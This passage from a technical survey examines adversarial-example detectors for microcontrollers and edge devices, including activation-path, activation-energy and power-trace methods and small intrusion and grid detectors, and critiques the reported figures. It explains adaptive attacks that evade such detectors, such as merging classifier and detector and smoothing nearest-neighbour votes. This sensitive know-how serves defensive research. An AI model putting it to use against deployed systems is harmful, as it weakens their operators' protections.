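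The encoder may take more space than the store. Zizzo and colleagues don't give the size of theirs. An encoder that connected all 16,384 values of a 32×32×16 layer to 32 outputs would have 524,288 weights, enough to fill the flash of the STM32F446RE in int8. Averaging the layer over 4×4 squares first would leave 1,024 values and reduce the encoder to about 33 KB, but it might also remove some of the changes that the detector relies on.

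Adding that encoder and 1,000 encodings would increase the MLPerf Tiny ResNet program from 183 kB to about 249 kB, or half of the chip's flash. The encoder can run before the software overwrites the layer's output, so it needs only a little over 1 KB of extra SRAM. The additional 65,000 multiplications are about 0.5% of the classifier's and would shorten the coin cell's 94-day life by about half a day.

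A version that stores fewer encodings fits easily on a microcontroller, but its detection rate is unknown. Zizzo and colleagues varied the length of the encodings but not the number stored. They found that longer encodings gave fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. A developer would have to repeat their tests with, say, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 encodings, including the adaptive attack each time. Storing only ten class averages would also require a different detection rule, because there would no longer be ten neighbors to count. The classifier is another obstacle, because adversarial training often fails on very small networks.

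A study of machine faults gives some idea of how well smaller summaries can work. *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing* (Angioli, Persson et al., 2026) compared ways of recognizing abnormal sounds from toy cars, the MLPerf Tiny anomaly-detection task. A nearest-neighbor search through all the training data needed 7.0 GB and reached an AUC of 0.80. The paper's own method feeds the sound through a small recurrent network with fixed weights and measures how far the network's final state lies from the normal pattern, which it summarizes in a single matrix. This method needed 24 KB and reached an AUC of 0.87.

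They also measured the benchmark's autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct normal sounds and flags sounds that it reconstructs badly. Its peak working memory was 1,168 KB in floating point and 524 KB in int8. Those figures were measured on a PC and include overhead that a microcontroller program would avoid. On a board with 512 KB of flash and 96 KB of SRAM, the int8 autoencoder took 270 KB of flash and 24.5 ms per input, while their method took 0.32 ms. However, an attacker can adapt to avoid detection, unlike a fault, so a summary that is good enough for detecting faults may be easy for an attacker to evade.

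### Following the path through the network

In *Ptolemy*, Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020) looked at which neurons produce the answer. Their basic method works backward from the predicted class, keeping the smallest set of neurons in each layer that supplies at least a share θ of the important values in the next layer. If an output of 1.0 sums contributions of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, the method keeps only the first neuron at θ = 0.5 and the first two at θ = 0.9. The neurons it keeps form the input's activation path.

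Before deployment, the developer combines the paths of correctly classified training images into one class path for each class. The class path grows little after about 100 images. The detector compares a new input's path with the class path of the predicted class. A random forest, which is a set of simple decision trees, then uses the overlap to decide whether the input is an attack.

The forest has 100 trees with an average depth of 12 and needs about 2,000 operations, which a microcontroller could run in microseconds. That is less than 0.1% of the computation needed for detection, and nearly all the rest goes to finding the path. With detection running in software alone, Gan and colleagues measured overheads of 15.4 times inference for AlexNet, an older image classifier, and 50.7 times for ResNet-50. At AlexNet's ratio, the coin cell would last about six days.

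They therefore designed extra hardware for a neural-network accelerator with 1.5 MB of SRAM. The additions include another 96 KB of SRAM and circuits for sorting. The design also relies on external memory, of which the cheaper versions need an extra 1.6 MB for AlexNet and 2.2 MB for ResNet-18. Gan and colleagues simulated it and did not build a chip. The table gives time and energy as multiples of ordinary inference:

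| Method | AlexNet, time | AlexNet, energy | ResNet-18, time | ResNet-18, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward, ranking contributions | 12.3 | 7.7 | 195.4 | 105.9 |
| Backward, fixed threshold | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Forward, fixed threshold | 1.02 | 1.16 | 2.1 | – |

The 2% overhead that they emphasize is the forward method's added time on AlexNet. The same method roughly doubles the time on ResNet-18.

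The most accurate version reached an average AUC of 0.94 on AlexNet against five attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Using only the last three layers gave almost the same AUC and took 1.1 times as long as inference.

That shortcut could make the idea more practical on a small chip. The convolutional layers of a standard ResNet-8 produce about 74,000 values. At one bit per value, storing paths for ten classes would take 92 KB for all of these layers, but only about 10 KB for the last two. The microcontroller would still have to find each input's path in software. Zizzo and colleagues, however, got the best results from early layers. The two results may be compatible, because Ptolemy records how the network arrived at its answer, while an encoding only records where the layer's output lies. They also come from different networks and attacks, so a developer would have to test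 both early and late layers.

Gan and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by changing each image until its activations resembled those of a real image from another class. Detection got worse as they matched activations in more layers, but they report that it remained effective. The average squared change per pixel value was 0.007, or typically about 21 of 255 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A more efficient attack may exist, because the attacker only needs to match enough of the path for the forest to classify the image as clean.

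### Averaging many shifted copies

A device could try to average out an attack instead of rejecting suspicious inputs. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this by shifting the image by up to d pixels in each direction, computing the network's internal features for every shifted copy, shifting the features back and averaging them. This takes (2d + 1)² forward passes, which is 9 for d = 1, 25 for d = 2 and 49 for d = 3.

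On CIFAR-10, the method raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under AutoAttack from 44.1% to 49.8%, without retraining. When the attacker knew about the shifts, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 53.6%, compared with 48.2% for the network alone. The paper doesn't give an AutoAttack result for that attacker.

A GPU can process the copies in parallel, but a microcontroller would have to process them in sequence. Nine passes would reduce the coin cell's life from 94 days to about ten, and 49 passes to about two. On ResNet-50, 49 passes raised peak memory from 158 MB to 650 MB, although running the copies in sequence would avoid much of that increase. Lao and colleagues acknowledge that the overhead matters where memory, time or power is tight, and found that averaging after only the first few layers also works, which would reduce it. RobustEdge and AdvScan are designed to use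 signals that take fewer resources to measure, namely activation energy and power consumption.

### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

A detector computes a score from the input, just as a classifier does, so an attacker who knows the detector can include its score in the attack. The attacker then searches for an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. If the detector was trained only on attacks against the classifier alone, nothing in its training made such images rare.

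Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, showed this for ten detectors. One way they did it was to merge the classifier and the detector into a single network with an extra class for "adversarial". The score of the extra class is

(d + 1) · max z

where z is the list of ordinary class scores and d is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the input. If the highest class score is 10 and d is 0.2, the extra class scores 12 and wins. If the attacker lowers d to −0.2, it scores 8 and the ordinary class wins. The attacker can now run a standard attack on the merged network and aim for any wrong class except the extra one.

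One of the ten detectors was a small network that read the intermediate layers of a ResNet on CIFAR-10. It caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples. Against C&W examples made without any knowledge of the detector, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with 28% false alarms. The attack on the merged network defeated it completely and increased the average length of the change from 0.169 to 0.227, which was still too small to see.

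The attacker may not need to extract the detector from the device. In a test on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner trained two such detectors on different halves of the data and attacked the first. The resulting images also evaded the second detector 84% of the time, and 98% of the time when the changes to the images were somewhat larger.

Another detector measured how close an input's final hidden-layer values were to those of training images from the predicted class, much like a nearest-neighbor check. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images looked more typical of their predicted class than the originals did. To evade the detector on MNIST, an attacker had to make changes almost twice as large, which people could begin to notice. Carlini and Wagner sped up this attack by using a random sample of 100 training images, which suggests that a small sample describes the classes fairly well and that the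 detector's store of training data might be reduced. The attack worked equally well when the attacker and the defender had different data, so an attacker doesn't need access to the store.

Nearest-neighbor checks have one apparent advantage. A stored image either counts as a neighbor or doesn't, so the count changes in jumps and gives the attacker no gradient. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, got around this by replacing each stored image's vote with a smooth curve:

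vote ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(α(D − η)))

D is the distance to the stored image, η is the typical distance to the farthest neighbor that still counts, and α sets how steep the curve is. The vote is close to 1 when D is well below η and close to 0 when D is well above it. The curve works much like the smooth substitute for int8 rounding.

They used it against Papernot and McDaniel's *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), the method that Zizzo and colleagues had adapted, which looks up neighbors at every layer of an ordinary network. On MNIST with a budget of 0.2, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 17.4%, whereas Papernot and McDaniel's own adaptive attack left it at 88.9%. Deep Latent Defence should be harder to fool because its classifier and encoders are adversarially trained, but Zizzo and colleagues tested it only with attacks that move toward the class average, not with ones that use a smooth vote.

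That difference of more than 70 points is a good reason to be cautious about adaptive tests by a detector's own designers. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although the designers of all 13 had attempted such tests. No single attack worked on every defense, so running a standard adaptive attack isn't enough. The same caution applies to *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023), which reports that detection on CIFAR-10 fell from almost 100% to no lower than 85% under two adaptive attacks.

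### Training the detector against its attacker

One response is to train the detector on attacks aimed at it. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) does this with a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. The training program repeatedly generates images that fool the classifier and mislead the current verifier, then trains the verifier to recognize their original class. In use, the device rejects an input if the verifier gives too low a probability to the class the classifier chose.

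They compared it with simpler detectors on ResNet-18 and attacked each one directly, using PGD at 8/255. They set every detector to reject about 5% of clean images. The table gives the percentage of successful adversarial examples that evaded the detector:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the class average | 100.0 | 97.0 | 99.7 |
| Simple classifier on the activations | 98.0 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
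| Classifier's own confidence | 99.4 | 97.2 | 99.9 |
| Verifier | 57.2 | 56.9 | 51.3 |
| Verifier, under a C&W-style attack | 95.6 | 94.5 | 37.6 |

The first row shows the published test closest to the store of ten class averages. On CIFAR-10, that detector's AUC was below 0.01, so the attacked images looked more normal than almost all the clean ones. A threshold strict enough to catch the attacks would also reject nearly every clean image. The classifier had no adversarial training, so the result might be less extreme in Deep Latent Defence, but it gives little reason to expect the 320-byte version to work well.

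The verifier did better because of its adversarial training. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, removing this training raised the evasion rate from 53.8% to 99.8%. Even with it, more than half of the PGD examples evaded the verifier, and on two of the three datasets, nearly all the C&W-style examples did too.

The size of the attack probably explains why STL-10 differs. The C&W-style attack could make a total change of length 3.0. The verifier had trained on changes of up to 8/255 per value, which give a length of at most 1.7 on a 32×32 color image, so the attack could exceed the training limit. On STL-10's 96×96 images, the same limit allows a length of 5.2, so the attack stayed below it.

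On a microcontroller, the verifier would be a second full network and would double the energy used per input. A developer could halve that energy by using the verifier alone as the classifier, but on CIFAR-10 it was about eight points less accurate than the original network on clean images (85.7% versus 93.4%). The main benefit of running both networks is therefore higher accuracy on clean images.

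## Detecting attacks from activation energy and power consumption

A detector that reduces each input to a single number needs much less memory than one that stores encodings or runs a second network. RobustEdge uses the average strength of a small network's activations, and AdvScan uses the similarity between the chip's power draw and an earlier recording. Both flag an input if its number falls outside the usual range for clean inputs.

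### Energy as average activation

RobustEdge is meant for devices that leave classification to a server. A camera sends its images over Wi-Fi, and a small detector on the camera holds back any that look adversarial. Moitra, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023), in *RobustEdge*, define the "energy" of a layer as the average magnitude of its outputs:

E = (1 / chw) Σ |Z|

Z is the layer's output, and c, h and w are its number of channels, height and width. Outputs of 0.2, −0.4 and 0.6 have an energy of 0.4. This is not physical energy, so it is not measured in joules.

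The detector has three convolutional layers with 8, 16 and 32 filters. With 3×3 filters, that makes 216 + 1,152 + 4,608 = 5,976 weights, or about 12 KB at 16 bits each. It trains on clean images and on PGD examples built against a separate classifier, with the loss

y(E − λₙ)² + (1 − y)(E − λₐ)²

where y is 1 for a clean image and 0 for an adversarial one. The target for clean images, λₙ, is 0.1 in every layer, and the target for adversarial images, λₐ, rises from 0.9 in the first layer to 2 in the third. A clean image with a first-layer energy of 0.3 adds 0.04 to the loss, and an adversarial one with an energy of 0.5 adds 0.16, so training pushes the two apart. It handles one layer at a time, freezing the finished layers and simulating low precision up to the current one.

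The detector amplifies the attacker's changes until they show up in the average, whereas Defensive Quantization is meant to stop small changes from growing. *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (Moitra, Kim and Panda, 2022), which describes an earlier version of the method, found that training made the detector's Lipschitz constant rise steeply from layer to layer.

### Stopping after the first layer

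The detector classifies many inputs before reaching the third layer. To set the thresholds, Moitra and colleagues run 1,000 clean images through the detector and record their energies at each layer. An input with an energy below the 62nd percentile counts as clean, and one above the 97th counts as adversarial. The detector runs the next layer only if the energy lies in between. The third layer has a single threshold, at the 92nd percentile.

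These settings largely determine the false-alarm rate. The detector would reject about 5% of clean images if an image's energies in the three layers were unrelated, and 8% if every layer ranked the images in the same order. In the tests on CIFAR-100, the detector reduced the share of clean images that were accepted and classified correctly from 62% to 59%, so it rejected about 4.8% of the clean images that the classifier would have got right.

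On a Raspberry Pi 4, one layer takes 0.3 ms, two take 0.6 ms and all three take 1.3 ms. Moitra and colleagues report that early exit cuts detection energy by 66%. If time falls by the same proportion, detection would average about 0.44 ms per image.

### Detection scores

The table gives results for the 16-bit detector. The error columns show the percentage of attacked images that the model misclassified without the detector, and the percentage that the model misclassified and the detector did not detect.

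| Attack | CIFAR-100, AUC | CIFAR-100, errors | TinyImageNet, AUC | TinyImageNet, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 4/255 | 0.965 | 95 → 0 | 0.973 | 95 → 0 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 0.980 | 95 → 0 | 0.978 | 97 → 0 |
| C&W | 0.80 | 89 → 6 | 0.70 | 94 → 10 |
| AutoAttack | 0.80 | 69 → 13 | 0.71 | 77 → 18 |
| Random noise | 0.973 | 77 → 0 | 0.975 | 71 → 0 |

AUC normally covers every threshold, so it shouldn't depend on the one in use. In the 2022 paper it does, which suggests that each score is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of clean images accepted at one threshold. A detector that catches every attack and rejects 5% of clean images would score 0.975, close to the PGD results. At the same rejection rate, a score of 0.70 would mean that it catches less than half of the C&W examples. But it must catch at least 84% of them for errors to fall from 94% to 10%, so either the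 score or the drop in errors is probably wrong.

AutoAttack also looks faulty here, because it includes a stronger form of PGD and yet fooled the undefended classifier less often than PGD did.

The row for random noise shows that the detector also responds to inputs that are not attacks. It caught noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps, as reliably as PGD. Rejecting such images is sensible if the classifier gets most of them wrong, but noise from a camera in dim light could raise alarms with no attacker present.

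The 2022 version did no better than chance (AUC 0.5) at detecting FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and up to 92% of the attacked images still fooled the classifier. The 2023 results leave out FAB. Moitra and colleagues call some of their tests white-box because the attacks came from the same classifier that supplied the training examples, but none of the attacks targeted the detector. The detector's energy has a usable gradient, so an attacker could add it to the attack's loss, as Carlini and Wagner did with other detectors.

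### Twenty-five times and 166 times

Moitra and colleagues report that RobustEdge needs 25 times less detection energy than a detector by Sterneck and colleagues and 64 times less than one by Metzen and colleagues. Both of those detectors read a classifier's intermediate layers, and the comparison includes the energy used to run the classifier up to those layers. A microcontroller that classifies its own images runs those layers anyway, so RobustEdge's advantage there would be much smaller.

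The other claim is that detection on the camera makes the whole system more than 166 times as energy-efficient as detection on the server. The paper's figures don't support this. Sending one CIFAR image takes 6.8 mJ, so sending 10,000 clean and 10,000 adversarial images takes 136 J. A perfect detector would halve that by saving the 68 J spent on adversarial images. Including the detectors' energy can't raise the improvement above 64 times, because their energy use differs by at most that factor. The figure of 166 may come from comparing only the energy of sending adversarial images with the energy of detecting them.

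All these figures come from simulations of a 45 nm accelerator with 32 processing units and 64 MB of external memory, a very different device from a microcontroller. Measurements on a Raspberry Pi are less favorable. Detection with early exit takes about 0.6 mJ per image, and sending an image takes 6.7 mJ. Since the detector checks every image, it saves energy only if more than about one image in ten is adversarial.

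A microcontroller could probably run the detector, though not in the usual 8-bit format, because Moitra and colleagues got good results at 12 and 16 bits but poor detection at 8 bits and below. If the layers keep a CIFAR image at 32×32, the first two produce 16 KB and 33 KB of 16-bit outputs. The third layer's outputs don't need to be stored, because the program only keeps a running sum. The three layers would take 5,976 × 1,024 ≈ 6.1 million multiplications, about half as many as ResNet-8. With early exit saving two-thirds of those, the coin cell would last about 81 days, compared with 94 without the detector. The 2022 paper counts only 500,000 operations, so the layers may shrink the image, in which case the detector would use even less energy.

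### Comparing power traces

AdvScan measures real electrical power. A chip draws slightly more or less current depending on the numbers it is processing, so an unusual pattern of activations might leave an unusual pattern in the supply current. Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, put a 10-ohm resistor in the supply line and record the voltage across it while the network runs its last layer. This recording is called a power trace. The method has four steps:

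1. Before deployment, record about 100 traces for each class, each from a different clean input.
2. Filter the traces to keep only a narrow band of frequencies around 26.25 MHz, where the traces have a consistent peak.
3. Pick one trace per class at random as the template, and calculate the correlation between it and each of the others. These values show how similar clean inputs of that class normally are.
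4. In use, record one trace, filter it and correlate it with the template for the class that the network predicted. Flag the input if a one-sample t-test gives a probability below 10⁻⁵.

Detection has to work from a single trace, because an attacker may submit an image only once. Paul and Zuzak first compared unfiltered traces of a clean and an adversarial image and could not tell them apart. They could see the difference after averaging 150 traces, or after filtering a single trace.

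They give the t-test as

t = (x̄ − μ₀) / (s / √n)

In the textbook version, x̄ is the average of n measurements, s is their standard deviation, and μ₀ is the average expected if nothing unusual is happening. Here, the test compares the average similarity of the clean traces with the similarity of one new trace.

Used this way, the formula would raise far too many alarms. Suppose 100 clean traces have an average similarity of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and a new clean trace scores 0.88. That score is an ordinary one standard deviation below average, but s/√n is 0.002, so t is 10 and the input fails the test. Any trace more than 0.47 standard deviations from the average would fail, which is about 64% of clean traces if the values follow a bell curve. The formula tests whether the average is exactly 0.88. To test whether 0.88 is a plausible value for one trace, the denominator should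 be s√(1 + 1/n), which gives a t of about 1 and no alarm. Since Paul and Zuzak report no false alarms, their program probably calculates something other than the printed formula.

### 318,400 inputs on two boards

They tested AdvScan on an STM32F303RC, which has a Cortex-M4 processor, and an STM32L562RE, which has a Cortex-M33. The attacks were FGSM and PGD, with budgets from 0.01 to 0.1 (about 3 to 26 brightness steps), and three versions of C&W. The table counts every error, all of which were missed attacks:

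| Task | Network | Inputs per board | Missed on M4 | Missed on M33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Two convolutional layers, one fully connected | 46,000 | 4 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 46,000 | 7 | 3 |
| Speech Commands | DS-CNN | 67,200 | 15 | 9 |

AdvScan missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms in 318,400 inputs. Paul and Zuzak don't say how many of the inputs were clean, so the share of attacks it caught can't be calculated. They describe all three networks as MLPerf Tiny models, although the benchmark has no MNIST task and its own ResNet is the smaller ResNet-8.

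*Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) used a similar method on the same type of M4 chip to check whether someone had altered a network's weights. It always used the same test input, which should be easier than comparing different images. It made no errors with five traces per check, but with three it wrongly reported an alteration in 26 to 77 of 100 checks on unaltered networks. The threshold was again 10⁻⁵, so false alarms should have been extremely rare even with three traces if the new traces had varied in the same way as the reference traces. Either the measurements drifted or the test did not work as described.

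The filter raises another doubt. The peak attributed to the chip's computation was at 225 kHz in Michscan but is at 26.25 MHz in AdvScan, exactly a quarter of the external converter's sampling rate. The chip's clock may have been synchronized with the converter, but the peak could also come from the converter itself. The filter is 20 kHz wide, and a 5,000-sample trace lasts only 48 µs, too short to separate frequencies less than about 21 kHz apart, so the filtered signal is close to a single sine wave. The correlation between two such waves depends mostly on their relative timing, so small differences in when recording starts could affect the result. Recording clean and adversarial inputs in random order would help rule this out.

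### Memory, time and extra circuitry

Each trace takes up 10 kB because the program stores 5,000 two-byte samples. The STM32F303RC has 48 KB of SRAM, less than the 69 kB of working memory that the MLPerf Tiny ResNet program uses in its baseline configuration. Even without the trace, running a ResNet-20 on this chip would require software that uses much less memory. Each class also needs its own template, and if the templates are as long as the traces, ten of them take up 100 kB of flash.

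AdvScan can run on the same chip as the network, using the chip's built-in analog-to-digital converter, or on a second microcontroller with an external converter:

| Setup | Sampling rate | Time from input to decision |
|---|---|---|
| Same chip | 5.1–5.3 million per second | 2.6 ms |
| Second chip, fast link (SPI) | 105 million per second | 12.6 ms |
| Second chip, I²C link | 105 million per second | 228 ms |
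| Second chip, slow link (UART) | 105 million per second | 871 ms |

The figures for a second chip include calculated transfer times. The device can wait for the decision before acting, or act at once and receive any alarm afterward.

Detection on the same chip adds about 1.64 ms to an inference that Paul and Zuzak time at 0.96 ms. That inference time can't be right for the ResNet, because 0.96 ms is only about 69,000 clock cycles at the M4 chip's top speed of 72 MHz, and even ResNet-8 needs 12.5 million multiplications. For a network that takes 100 ms, detection would add less than 2% to the inference time.

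The version on one chip may also not work as well as the results suggest. Its converter takes 5.1 million samples per second, so it can distinguish frequencies only up to about 2.6 MHz, a tenth of the frequency the filter is supposed to keep. The detection results therefore probably come from the external converter. That converter and a second microcontroller could easily cost more than the $3 chip they protect.

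Paul and Zuzak give no energy figures. In the coin-cell example, the chip draws 30 mW at 3 V, which is a current of 10 mA. A 10-ohm resistor would therefore waste 1 mW, about 3% of the total. With the extra processing, the cell would last about 90 days instead of 94, not counting the power used by the converter.

The circuit that measures power could also help an attacker steal the model. Huckelberry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers reconstructed neural networks on two microcontrollers from their electromagnetic emissions, which vary with the computation much as power does. One countermeasure is to make the power draw random or uniform, but that would remove the signal AdvScan depends on.

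### Temperature, other boards and natural noise

A power trace also changes with temperature, the chip's age and whatever else the chip is doing. Paul and Zuzak acknowledge this and suggest recording new reference traces from time to time. They did not test AdvScan at different temperatures. They also calibrated each of the two boards separately, so the results don't show whether a reference recorded on one STM32F303RC would work on another.

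If it doesn't, a manufacturer would have to record about 1,000 traces on every unit for a ten-class network, which would take less than two minutes at 100 ms per inference. Recalibrating a sensor in the field is harder because it requires inputs known to be clean. The recordings also relied on signals that the program sent before and after the last layer. Without access to the program, a user would have to find that layer by its pattern in a longer trace, which Paul and Zuzak propose but did not try.

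They didn't test naturally noisy inputs either, such as a spoken command in a loud room. Clean inputs that the network misclassifies are another likely source of false alarms. AdvScan is supposed to flag an image classified as a 6 if its power trace differs from that of a real 6, so it might also flag a badly written 0 that the network mistakes for a 6. It would be useful to report false alarms separately for these inputs.

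### An attacker who knows about the power test

Paul and Zuzak tested an attacker who knows AdvScan's threshold and reduces the size of a large perturbation until AdvScan no longer flags the image. In all 500 runs for each attack, the network classified the final image correctly. But this attacker only changes the perturbation's size and does not search for one that would produce a normal power trace.

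A better attack would require only the full model, which Paul and Zuzak assume the attacker may have, and no power measurements. The last layer of a ResNet-20 multiplies 64 values by fixed weights to produce the class scores. If an adversarial image produced the same 64 values as a clean image of the target class, the chip would do the same arithmetic for both, and the traces would differ only by noise. The attacker could search for an image whose values come close to those of a clean image of the target class, much as Gan and colleagues did when they tried to evade Ptolemy.

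Ordinary attacks may already do this to some extent. Carlini and Wagner found that most adversarial CIFAR-10 images looked more typical of their predicted class in the final hidden layer than the original images did, so it is odd that AdvScan works best on the last layer.

Paul and Zuzak's explanation is that attacks cause abnormal activations. To support it, they altered images of 0 so that the network classified them as 6, and showed that the last layer's activations were far from those for clean 0s. But those activations are the class scores, so they had to change for the classification to change. Comparing the altered images' scores with those of clean 6s would be a fairer test.

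### What zero false alarms can establish

A device that runs one inference per second makes 86,400 a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean 864 false alarms a day. If the device also faced ten attacks a day and caught them all, only about one alarm in 87 would be real. RobustEdge's false-alarm rate of about 4.8% would produce more than 4,000 false alarms a day. AdvScan's threshold of 10⁻⁵ implies a little under one a day, or about 315 a year, but only if the similarity values still follow a normal distribution more than four standard deviations from the average. Paul and Zuzak checked this fit with 100 values per class, far too few to test it that far from the average.

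Finding no false alarms in a test doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in N independent clean inputs is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves reasonably plausible, which is roughly 3/N:

| Clean inputs with no false alarm | Highest plausible rate | False alarms per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 2,550 |
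| 1,000 | 0.30% | 258 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 26 |
| 159,200 | 0.0019% | 1.6 |

The last row assumes that half of AdvScan's 318,400 inputs were clean. To show that false alarms occur less than once a month, a developer would need to run about 7.8 million clean inputs without a false alarm, which would take 90 days of continuous operation.

The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match the conditions where the device will be used. Ninety days of testing in a laboratory at constant temperature would not show how the device behaves outdoors, where one cold night could shift every trace. If the shift were large enough, nearly every inference would raise an alarm until someone recorded a new reference.

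## Small attack-resistant detectors for network and power-grid data

Small neural networks can also detect attacks on other systems. An intrusion detector classifies network traffic records as normal or malicious, and a power-grid detector does the same with meter readings. In these systems the classifier is itself the detector, and the adversarial example is usually a malicious record that an attacker has altered to pass as normal.

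### Records that could not exist

All the pixels in an image share one scale, and an attacker can change one without changing the rest. A traffic record is different. It summarizes a connection in fields with different units, such as the number of packets and the number of bytes. Developers often rescale every field to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.03 (close to the usual 8/255 for images) means something different for each one. In this made-up example, an attack raises four fields by the full budget:

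| Field | Range | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 0–1,000 | 10 | 40 |
| Bytes | 0–1,000,000 | 6,000 | 36,000 |
| Mean packet size (bytes) | 0–1,500 | 600 | 645 |
| Destination port | 0–65,535 | 443 | 2,409 |

No connection could produce the altered record, because 36,000 bytes in 40 packets is a mean of 900 bytes per packet, not 645. Correcting the mean to 900 would raise it by 0.2 of its range, far over the budget. The new port number also belongs to a different service, so the traffic would no longer reach its target.

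*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) adds validity to the definition of an allowed perturbation:

Δ(x) = { δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ satisfies Ω }

Ω is a set of four kinds of rules, which specify the fields an attacker cannot change, the limits of each field, the type of each field (for example, a count must be a whole number), and the relationships between fields.

Many studies enforce only some of these rules. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of 53 studies, sorts the rules into three groups and finds that only 13 cover all three. *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* (2025) applies the ordinary FGSM formula to traffic records, with no term to keep them valid. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) runs five attacks without such rules and acknowledges that they may have produced impossible records.

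A detector that resists every change of up to 0.03 also resists the valid changes of that size, so ignoring the rules doesn't overstate its robustness within the budget. But the budget itself is questionable for traffic data. For images, it is meant to keep changes too small for a person to notice. Nobody looks at a traffic record, so the attacker's main limit is that the traffic must still serve its purpose. An attacker could easily wait a minute between packets, which might change the duration field by far more than 0.03, and a test with a small budget would miss that.

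The most realistic test is to alter the traffic itself and then compute the record from it, but this is slow. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) cites experiments on malware, botnets and text suggesting that altering the record's fields directly, while keeping their values valid, can be an effective substitute that takes much less computation.

### Meter readings and electric vehicles

In a vehicle-to-microgrid system, electric cars supply power to small local grids, for example during an outage. Smart meters report each microgrid's demand, and a classifier near the meters checks the readings because false ones could send the cars to the wrong place. *Adversarial Machine Learning-Based Anticipation of Threats Against Vehicle-to-Microgrid Services* (Omara and Kantarci, 2022) describes an attacker who intercepts messages between the microgrids and a 5G base station, uses them to train a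 substitute for the classifier, and plans false readings with that substitute.

Omara and Kantarci (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Detection Frameworks for Vehicle-to-Microgrid Services in Edge Computing*, tried to make the classifier smaller without losing its resistance to such attacks. Their EMSx data covers solar generation and energy demand at 70 industrial sites. They created malicious readings with six functions that reduce the reported power, skip some reports or alter readings according to the time-of-use price. The functions are based on a study of electricity theft, where customers gain by reporting less than they use. A microgrid trying to attract more cars would have to report more demand than it has, which these functions may not cover.

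They also added readings generated by adversarial attacks, an approach that comes from Omara's doctoral work. *Optimized AI Detection Methods for Countering Adversarial Attacks Against Vehicle-to-Microgrid Services* (Omara, 2024) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce the adversarial records. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into artificial records, and a second network, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In the thesis, the classifier trained on both legitimate and adversarial records and detected 90.2% of the adversarial ones.

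This resembles adversarial training, but the 2025 paper doesn't describe generating new records as the classifier's weights change, a step that ensemble adversarial training omits. It also doesn't mention any rules for what counts as a valid record. Someone who controls a meter can report any number, but solar output at midnight would look suspicious. Generated records often break such rules, and the 2025 review cites one study in which up to 99% were invalid.

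### From 20 MB to 1.35 MB

The compression has two stages. First, an automatic search looks for the most accurate network designs, whatever their size, using the results so far to predict which design to try next. Second, the program trains each of the best designs, prunes it, quantizes it to a format such as int8, and fine-tunes it.

The pruning step estimates how much removing a weight would change the loss, which is roughly the weight times its gradient. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.005, and a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.02, so the program removes the larger weight first. A third technique, projection, keeps only the combinations of a layer's outputs that vary most. Omara and Kantarci list it as part of their method, but their printed algorithm does not include it.

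The program keeps the network with the highest score:

score = w₁ · accuracy + w₂ · F1 + w₃ · (1 − compressed size / original size)

F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision) with the share of malicious records caught (recall). The three weights are equal, so shrinking a network from 1.35 MB to 0.35 MB would offset losing two points of both accuracy and F1. The score has no term for detection under attack, so the search could select a small, accurate network that is easy to fool.

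| Model | Size | Inference time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 MB | 3.2 s | 94.5% |
| Quantized only | 6.5 MB | 2.74 s | 89.9% |
| Pruned only | 13 MB | 2.4 s | 87.0% |
| Projected only | 9.5 MB | 2.1 s | 88.5% |
| Full method | 1.35 MB | 0.9 s | 92.7% |

The full method produces a smaller, more accurate network than any single technique does. The search or the fine-tuning may explain this if the other compressed models didn't also receive it.

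The times can't be for one reading on a small device. Omara and Kantarci describe a network with four convolutional layers and a fully connected layer with 1,024 outputs. If its input is a series of 16 values, it has about 4.9 million weights, which matches the 20 MB, and needs about 12 million multiplications, about as many as ResNet-8. A GPU should finish these in milliseconds, so the 3.2 seconds probably cover many readings or include the time to start the program.

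Omara and Kantarci ran simulations and did not put the network on a device. At 1.35 MB, it is too large for the STM32F746ZG's 1 MB of flash but would fit in the 2 MB of the STM32F767ZI. Averaging the inputs to the fully connected layer over time would be a simpler change and might save as much memory. In the 16-value version, that layer holds about 4.2 million of the weights, and averaging would leave the whole network with about 1.2 million, or 1.2 MB in int8 without any pruning. The effect on accuracy is unknown.

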